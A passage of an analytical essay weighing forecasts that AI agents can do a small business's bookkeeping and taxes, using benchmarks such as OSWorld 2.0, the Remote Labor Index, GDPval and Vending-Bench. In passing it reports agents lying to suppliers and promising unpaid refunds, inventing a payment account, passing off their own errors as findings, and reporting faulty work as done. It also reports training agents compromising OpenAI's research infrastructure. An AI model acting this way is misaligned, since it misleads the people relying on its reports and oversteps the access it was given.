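Some of these failures come from the harness, which usually leaves one agent to do the work, remember everything and decide when it has finished. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides these jobs among three copies of the same model. A manager, which can't see the computer, keeps a list of what is done, missing or uncertain, and sets the next subtask. An executor carries it out with a fresh memory. An auditor then inspects the files and screens but isn't allowed to change them. The manager marks something as done only after the auditor confirms it.

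| Test | Model | Usual harness | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWORLD 2.0, all 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWORLD 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |

All four rows show full completion or an equivalent pass rate. With the new harness, Qwen completed six more OSWORLD 2.0 tasks and Opus 4.7 completed five more. These gains may partly reflect different tools, because the new harness could switch between the screen and a command line, while the comparison runs took one action at a time. The WeaveBench result is better evidence because its tasks mix screen work with commands, and Ma and colleagues used the same model and the same coding harness, Claude Code, in both conditions.

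Recorded runs from two tasks show how the new harness raised scores. In one WeaveBench task, Qwen alone kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and sent later executors to collect the remaining evidence, and the score rose from 59% to 92%. In another, Qwen alone stopped when a document's headings looked right, although it had not applied the styles as the task required, and it scored zero. With the new harness, an auditor checked all 15 headings in the underlying file, and the score rose to 89%.

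These improvements can make a weak model produce much more text. Qwen's output on OSWORLD 2.0 rose from about 29,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task to 104,000. But Opus 4.7 used a third fewer tokens with the new harness on 17 WeaveBench games, and its average score rose from 68% to 81%. A stronger model probably needs fewer rounds of correction.

Other researchers have had success with a much simpler design. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Freehand* (December 2026) that fixed instructions and special tools help weak models but hold strong ones back. Their harness gives the model a command line, control over its own memory and a usage meter. Across five kinds of task and three families of leading models, it produced better results at lower cost than mainstream harnesses. This is consistent with the case for an auditor, because a strong model may do best when it plans its own work and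 something else checks the result. But it also suggests that elaborate management will become less useful as models improve.

Ma and colleagues point out that an auditor can't supply an ability the model lacks. If an agent wrongly treats a family holiday as a business trip, an auditor running on the same model may make the same mistake. The auditor would be more likely to detect a payment on the bank statement that has no matching receipt.

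## Bookkeeping, tax and other whole jobs given to AI agents

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by Penrose Labs, measures whether AI models can keep a company's books, which is a large part of Patel's tax job. Unlike the expense claim in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which covers a single trip, the books cover every payment in a year, and each month starts from the previous month's balances.

### Closing the books month after month

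Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes how Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and asked them to close its books. Closing a month means recording every transaction in the right account, checking the records against the bank and settling the final balances. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but the gap grew in later months.

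Bookkeeping makes such drift likely, because balances carry over. If $B_m$ is the balance of an account at the end of month $m$, and $F_m$ is the net amount that the month's entries add, then

$$B_m = B_{m-1} + F_m$$

and the error in the balance is the sum of the errors in every month so far:

$$E_m = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m$$

A mistake made in January is still in the December balance unless someone corrects it. The total error grows faster when the agent repeats the same mistake. After twelve months, an error made every month adds up to twelve times one month's error, while unrelated errors partly cancel out and typically add up to about three and a half times. Repetition is probably common, since an agent that looks up how it treated a supplier last month will tend to do the same again.

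Only some of these errors affect taxes. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year of software, and an agent charges all of it to January, where an accountant would usually spread it over the year. January's profit is then $11,000 too low and each later month's is $1,000 too high, so the annual total is correct by the end of December. If the agent instead records a $1,000 monthly loan repayment as an expense, the annual profit is $12,000 too low, and the error carries over into the tax return.

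Being within 1% is also less impressive for some accounts than for others. A bank balance should match the bank's own figure to the cent, while an estimate of future bad debts could easily be off by 1%.

More recent models do well on separate pieces of the work. DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 workflows, such as classifying a transaction, reconciling a bank statement or closing a month. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best accuracy of 77.3%. In a later article, DualEntry's finance chief, Woosung Chun, reported 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4 on the same tasks. According to ERP News, models got more than 90% of transaction classifications and journal entries right but did much worse on more complex work such as the month-end close.

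DualEntry has a commercial reason to stress what a model can't do without extra software. Digits, which also sells accounting software, has the same incentive, so it is more persuasive when it concedes that the best models can now categorise transactions as accurately as people do, with no special system around them. But an agent that categorises 1,000 transactions with 90% accuracy still leaves 100 wrong entries. The month-end close is supposed to catch those errors, and models are worse at the close than at categorising.

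### Calculating a return and collecting what goes into it

Preparing a tax return means working out what the business earned and spent, then applying the tax rules to those figures. TaxCalcBench, which the tax-software company Column Tax released in 2025, tests only the second step. It gives a model all the taxpayer's information and asks for a completed federal return. The best models of the time got fewer than a third of the returns right, even though the returns were fairly simple. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and made mistakes about who was eligible for tax credits.

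This score is probably far too low for current models, which have improved greatly at mathematics and programming since then. It also matters less for an agent that has a computer, because the agent can type figures into a tax program, and these programs have done the arithmetic for decades. In the United States, the owner of a one-person business usually reports its profit on a schedule attached to the personal return. Most of the difficulty is in getting the income and expenses on that schedule right.

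A perfect score on TaxCalcBench would be weak evidence for Patel's forecast, because the test supplies the information that Patel wants an agent to find. AccountingBench is closer to the task Patel describes, but it also starts with the company's financial data already in one place.

People are nevertheless giving tax work to agents. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* describes a user who gave both models the same business tasks, including tax preparation and an audit of email subscriptions, and scored them on quality, time and cost. Neither model was better overall, although Fable 5.1 tended to produce more detailed work that addressed likely questions. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because a detailed return can still omit income. The user also chose the tasks and judged the results, so the test relied on the checking that a business owner would like to avoid.

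### Agents in charge of a business

In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending machine business for months. The agent starts with a small sum of money, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more on average than the one person who tried the task, but some runs of every model collapsed, for example because the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived.

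A second version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Andon Labs found that it had also lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds it never paid, neither of which lowered its score. An agent trained to produce large tax refunds might similarly learn to invent deductions.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. People did the physical work. The store lost money. Claude sold goods below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second phase later that year, newer Claude models with better tools for tracking costs and customers mostly made a profit, though employees could still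 talk them into bad deals. Better record-keeping seems to have accounted for part of the improvement, which is encouraging for bookkeeping, but a supplier who wants to be paid twice could try the same kind of persuasion on a bookkeeping agent.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports newer results from ORGWorld, a simulated organisation where agents work nine-hour days. Their responsibilities change during the day, and they must follow company rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's outcome were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time. The real figure could be much higher if its failures are concentrated on particular kinds of day.

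### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept an agent's work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, so they are much longer than the workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

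Three trained reviewers decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but agents fail nearly every project, so reviewers could reach high agreement simply by rejecting everything.

The July 2026 results in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November results come from a comparison that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

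| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%, because reviewers could grade only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

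The best score has doubled about every three months. That can't go on for long, since one more doubling would bring it to 83%. Some of the rise comes from changes in how the agents were set up. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By July, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in almost the same setup, so a large part of the improvement must come from the models.

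Early failures were usually obvious. According to Scale Labs, 45.6% of failed projects were amateurish, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between two drawings. By July the failures were harder to spot. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional.

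The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The judge matched the human results for the older models the researchers had calibrated it on, but it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Reported success rates for real work therefore depend heavily on whether people or an AI judged the results.

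This also limits the savings. The median project cost the client $200. If Fable 5 had reached its $150 spending cap on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, although most projects finished below the cap. More importantly, a client would have had to find the one good result in six, and an AI judge couldn't reliably do that. Tax work is easier to check because a bank statement can reveal a missing payment without anyone having to judge quality.

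On the Remote Labor Index, agents do about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better on the long ones, which doesn't fit the time-horizon method. The Center for AI Safety points out that models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but can finish in minutes some programming work that takes a person hours. Success may still fall with length within each kind of work, as it does in software, and combining different kinds may hide this. But whether an agent can do a 40-hour tax job may depend more on the kind of work than on its length.

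### Why GDPval gives a different impression

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, also compares AI work with that of professionals. People with long experience in 44 occupations wrote its tasks from their own work. Other experts compare an AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. *Behold Mythos!* reported that in June Claude Fable 5 took the lead on GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs.

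The same GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. A reader might expect mass automation within months or conclude that agents were almost useless, depending on which of the two results they saw.

Both tests compare the AI with a professional and count a tie as a success, so a stricter rule can't explain much of the gap. Length can't explain much of it either, if success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with human time. The subject matter probably explains most of it. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well, while many freelance projects need a working 3D model or an animation timed to a voiceover. The few projects that agents completed early on included sound effects and logos, as well as report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to GDPval's office work.

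GDPval's tasks are also tidier. Epoch AI argues that researchers favour clean tasks with a definite end for benchmarks because they need to run and score them regularly. It says this is why parity on GDPval had so little visible effect on the economy. The freelance projects also have a definite end, but one may require a dozen files that must all be consistent.

Results can shift a lot when a test changes the quality it requires. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, meaning useful without any edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, "superior" quality, never rose above 50%, however long the task. These results don't support Fortune's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed on jobs with multiple steps, because a task can have many steps and still need only adequate work, as a tax return does.

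*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), criticises GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They think a test of the best models should cover work where those models are worth their price, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking what the best models can do, but GDPval's broad sample of ordinary office work is more relevant to a small firm's taxes.

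I expect agents' results on tax work to be closer to their results on GDPval than to those on the Remote Labor Index, because a tax return consists of numbers and text.

But in both tests, the worker starts with the brief and the files. Scale Labs left out every project that needed direct contact with the client, so a high score on either test can't show that an agent would get a missing invoice from a supplier.

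### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

At Epoch AI, the people who normally do a task decided whether an agent had done it well enough. In the February 2026 article, researcher Anson Ho tried three of his own tasks and gave a date for each:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
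| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task is the closest to tax work because it consists of tedious steps across several websites. It usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text and began reading the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

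Ho expects agents to have even odds of doing this two-hour chore in the same year that Patel gives them even odds of doing a week of tax work, so at least one of the two dates is probably well off. Ho's date looks too late, because he relied partly on METR's 2025 finding that agents' computer use lagged far behind their software work, and agents have since become much better at operating browsers.

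Epoch AI's larger test, published in October, used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, regard that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision. The missing 35% may also contain the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.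 Anyone correcting that report would first have to notice that the finding was false.

Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful, but the average could then stay near 65% even as Epoch hands more tasks to AI.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although the two named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Fable 5.2 is also the model that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The two results are compatible, since a model can produce acceptable work on two projects in five and still be too unreliable for an employer.

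Even success on all of Epoch's tasks wouldn't amount to automating the jobs. Ho gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If an AI wrote better questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks forecasters who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI can do it will usually expect automation too early. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Patel's tax forecast is easier to meet in this respect, because it covers only one of a general manager's projects.

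### Where the two tax forecasts stand

The tax job breaks down into steps for which there is very uneven evidence:

| Step | What agents do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find receipts in email and on websites | Find most of them in simulated inboxes and portals | Tests on real accounts, with logins and sites that block automated visitors |
| Notice that something is missing | Strong models sometimes stop and ask | Enough test tasks to measure how often |
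| Write to people for invoices | Draft and send messages | Tests with real suppliers who reply late or not at all |
| Separate business from private spending | Categorise ordinary transactions about as well as people | The owner's knowledge of what an unusual purchase was for |
| Keep a year of books consistent | Came within 1% after one month in 2025, then drifted | Results for the newest models over a full year |
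| Fill in the return | Operate forms and tax software | Accuracy on a real business's return |
| Point out doubtful items | Seldom mention their own mistakes | A reliable way to make them do so |
| Send it to the IRS | Can click the button | The taxpayer's signature |

Filling in forms is probably the smallest remaining problem. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for online forms and customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both scores presumably include partial credit. At Astra's speed, an agent's working time is unlikely to delay a tax return.

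Needing the owner's signature shouldn't count against an agent either, because a US taxpayer has to sign the return under penalty of perjury even when an accountant has done all the work. An agent should be judged on how much the owner has to check before signing. In the office test by Artificial Analysis, agents usually reported faulty work as done without mentioning any limitation. An owner who gets such a report can't tell whether the return is correct without going through the receipts again.

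Correspondence is the largest step that the tests above don't measure. Unlike the simulated user in OSWORLD 2.0, a real supplier may take a week to reply, send the wrong invoice and need a second reminder. The agent, or the harness around it, has to remember what it is waiting for and resume the job when the reply comes. None of this seems especially hard.

Douglas's forecast for expense receipts by the end of 2026 is half right. Agents can collect receipts and prepare a claim that a person then corrects. They can't yet do this reliably on their own, since even the best models fully complete fewer than half of the workflows in OSWORLD 2.0. His forecast that agents would tell the user what they are unsure about has been less accurate, although he called this somewhat tricky.

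The forecast for the whole tax job is harder to score, because Douglas made it conditional on someone at an AI company putting in the effort. The memory system and account access that Bricken thought necessary now exist in some form. But none of these tests shows an agent starting from a real business's inbox and filing a correct return. Patel restated the forecast without Douglas's condition, and that version will almost certainly prove wrong, because agents won't do the whole job dependably by the deadline, even if some owners with simple finances get one to do it this winter.

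Patel's date of 2028 is still two years away. So far 2026 has gone much as he expected, with impressive demonstrations but no agent that handles the whole project. The rise from 6 to 99 acceptable freelance projects in about a year makes his even odds look reasonable, and perhaps cautious, though the forecast could still fail if agents can't handle the invoices.

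## Feedback, training data and learning on the job

Before an agent can do a week of tax work reliably, an AI company will probably have to train it on long jobs, which can slow training as well as performance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better ones. If the score depends on the finished result, the model can't learn from an attempt until it ends.

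### Why long tasks are slow to learn from

When the score is a plain pass or fail, one attempt teaches the model most if the result was hard to predict. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a result, measured in bits, is

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when $p$ is 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always fails. Two invented tasks show how quickly it shrinks:

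| Task | Success rate | Time per attempt | Information per attempt | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 bit | 30 bits |
| Long | 5% | 2 hours | 0.29 bits | 0.14 bits |

An hour of practice on the short task yields about 200 times as much information as an hour on the long one. A "fail" on the long task also doesn't show which step went wrong. In the 493-step expense claim from *OSWORLD 2.0*, one of the faults was a wrong location for the daily allowance, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

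In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, which also contains his tax forecast, Patel gave slow feedback as one of three reasons for doubting the Anthropic researchers. An agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right, and screenshots and video take more computing power to process than text.

He also thought there was too little training data. Language models learned from a huge amount of free text on the internet, but nobody had a comparable amount of data on people using computers. Patel quoted a comparison by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, to trying to train GPT-4 in 1980. Even with enough computing power, all the text available then would have been far too little.

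Patel's remaining reason was that methods which look simple in hindsight take years to get working. Training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds obvious, yet he counted two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained mainly to reason in this way, though the gap was closer to a year and a half. He expected computer use to be harder than maths and coding.

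Patel was not certain about any of this. He acknowledged that text alone might have taught models a lot about how programs are laid out, and that models good at writing web pages might generate millions of toy programs to practise on.

### Practice environments

AI companies have mostly responded by building practice environments. Each is built much like a benchmark task, with a program that checks the result. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build these environments, for instance to teach models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel.

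These environments remove some of the delay. A simulated supplier can answer an email in seconds, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once on copies of the same tax portal. A task with 27 checkpoints could also give up to 27 times as much information per attempt as a single pass or fail. Long practice is still expensive, even without a week's wait for each result.

Slow feedback has held agents back less than Patel expected, at least on jobs of the length he mentioned. The median *OSWORLD 2.0* workflow takes a person 1.6 hours, and the best full-completion score on its leaderboard more than doubled within six months of launch. Agents also work faster than people. GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task there, so at the same ratio to human time it would need roughly 17 hours for a forty-hour job, which is slow for training but feasible.

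The shortage of data slowed progress even less on common software, where the best OSWorld score nearly doubled in about a year. The shortage still seems to matter on less familiar systems, such as the unusual versions of Linux on which MiniMax M3 did so badly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers similar evidence. It found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that has received less attention in training. The WeirdML evidence is thin because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Still, a small business may well have to use a small bank's clumsy portal, which probably resembles the unusual Linux systems more than it resembles Excel.

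Patel's point about slow methods held up well in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons on METR's tasks by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had been somewhat faster than in 2024, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days rather than every 185, but without any very large jumps.

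Progress has sped up further since then. In December 2025 Patel was still citing Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like the one from one GPT generation to the next. No company can have expanded its training that much in a year, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or much of the improvement in 2026 came from something other than reinforcement learning, possibly pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

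Patel didn't anticipate that letting agents practice could be dangerous. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Training on real inboxes and bank accounts would be even riskier, so security may limit how realistic the practice can be.

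### Length and checkability

In software, a very long task can be easier for an agent than a short one if the agent can easily check its own work. In early 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that public models probably had 50% time horizons of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected only about four times as long.

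He based this partly on his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. Planned Obsolescence mentions similar feats, including a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run).

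When work is easy to check, the company has a clear score to train the agent on, and the agent can correct itself on the job. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats the process. A bad decision is then usually not critical, because the agent has more chances to notice and correct it.

This doesn't make agents dependable. Greenblatt thought their 90% horizon on the same kind of software was only hours or days. They also did much worse when he asked them to improve on an AI research task that people had already optimised well, making between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

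Greenblatt distinguishes work that an agent can check for itself from work that only its developer can readily check, for instance against stored answers during training. Other work is hard for anyone to check. In his view, performance drops most when the agent loses the ability to check itself. A small business's administration includes all of these:

| Part of the work | What shows whether it is right | Who can check it, and when |
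|---|---|---|
| Reconciling the books with the bank | The totals match | The agent, within seconds |
| Finding receipts | Each payment has one | The agent, at once, except for cash |
| Getting a supplier's invoice | It arrives | The agent, perhaps weeks later |
| Separating business from private spending | An accountant agrees | A developer with past returns; often not the agent alone |
| Claiming a doubtful deduction | The tax authority accepts it | The authority, years later or never |
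| Pressing a good customer to pay | The customer pays and comes back | Hard for anyone, since a lost customer may not say why |

Most of the hours in Patel's tax job probably go into receipts, invoices and reconciliation, so the work is easier to check than many other forty-hour jobs. This is a reason to expect agents to manage it earlier than a general forecast for office work would imply. Slow feedback can also be clear. The agent may wait three weeks for the supplier's invoice, for example, but its arrival will be unambiguous.

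But the agent has to run the checks. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* rarely looked for their own mistakes, even though they could have compared many of their files with the source documents.

One attempt to confirm Greenblatt's explanation with METR's data did not succeed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had an AI grader rate METR's tasks on features such as how cheaply an agent could check its exact score. For each task and model, the analysis then calculated

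$$r = \bar{s} - \hat{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the model's average success on the task and $\hat{s}$ is the success that its time-horizon curve predicts. If cheap checking explains which tasks are unexpectedly easy, tasks with that feature should have a high $r$. The analysis averaged the results for four leading models of early 2026, and its first results looked unpromising. This is fairly weak evidence against Greenblatt, because METR chose tasks that a program can score in the first place. A set with few hard-to-check tasks can't show much about how they differ from the rest.

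### Work that needs judgement

In November 2026, METR tried to fill a gap by including more tasks that call for judgement. The update by Kinniment and colleagues contained these alongside the longer software tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the judgement tasks.

In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had probably used the same material before, since METR (2026) lists a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Opus 5.5 in September.

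The count of zero useful designs makes progress look slower than it was. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that when every result falls short of what a user would accept, models can improve with each generation without the user noticing. The designs fit this pattern, having moved from clearly below that standard to borderline above it. If this improvement continues, useful designs could appear fairly suddenly.

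The two tasks also differ in how a developer could train models for them. A program can compare a model's scores for arguments with the human ratings, so a company could train models on this task at a large scale. To judge a new test for AI systems, an expert has to read it and perhaps try it out. Greenblatt believes that models' judgement improves much more slowly than their general ability as agents, and that this judgement doesn't transfer well from one field to another. Good judgement about code may therefore not help much with business expenses.

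Even in software, automatic checks can miss much of what makes work acceptable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix issues in real software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR reviewed a sample by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. Agents have improved since, but maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing code in METR's March 2026 comparison.

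Newer models still seem to improve most on tasks that are easy to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks, mainly because of how it performed in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

Results from real research work are more mixed. In Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Inference code is presumably easier to test than a research idea, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. As Greenblatt also noted, some software is hard to build by trial and error, including systems in which many computers have to work together.

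Greenblatt thought in March that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam more recently put the gap at more than 30 times and argues that it is growing. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, but Naam's makes Greenblatt's look too small.

### Learning the job

Patel's deeper doubt was about whether models can learn after training. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips to post. These are short, self-contained language tasks, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. A human editor might start no better but would learn from mistakes and from what the audience liked, while the model did not improve with use.

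Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Models did adapt during a session. After Patel had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for later ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve enough of this context, so the programming agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

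This is why Patel disagreed with Bricken about jobs. Bricken had said that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, because collecting the data for each task was easy enough. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

By December Patel was also arguing from the growth of practice environments. If models will soon learn on the job, he wrote, there is little point in having them practise every program beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel agreed but thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job has hundreds of such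 details. People are valuable, he argued, because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these details.

The either-or is too strict, because Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach a model to use a browser once rather than separately in every company, and a developer could do that however well its models learned afterwards. His argument is much stronger for details that differ between companies. In tax work, these might include a supplier that always bills late, or a regular payment whose purpose only the owner knows. Tax work has far fewer such details than video editing, and the owner could write most of them down. This may be why Patel's date for an even chance of AI doing the taxes was four years earlier than his date for human-like learning.

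Greenblatt replied to the June version in a comment. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that automating office work on a large scale would need further AI progress, but he thought the difference between models and people was one of degree. People at work notice when something goes well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. He thought reinforcement learning could train an agent in a similar way on its ordinary work. In his view, this currently works less well because models judge their own results less reliably and learn less from each experience, but both were improving. He also suspected that fairly simple extra training would fix models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy-to-use feature.

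Greenblatt supported this with a comparison of computing power. He estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much from each calculation as a person does would very quickly become far better than any person. He therefore expected companies to automate AI research before models matched the best human learners, with large amounts of practice making up for slow learning.

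Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* writer who had likened the tax milestone to a superhuman coder, put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about the tax milestone but differed on learning because he expected automated programmers to speed up AI research so much that ideas otherwise due in 2032 would arrive soon after the programmers did. Until then, companies could make do with extra training every week, and later every day, on data from real jobs.

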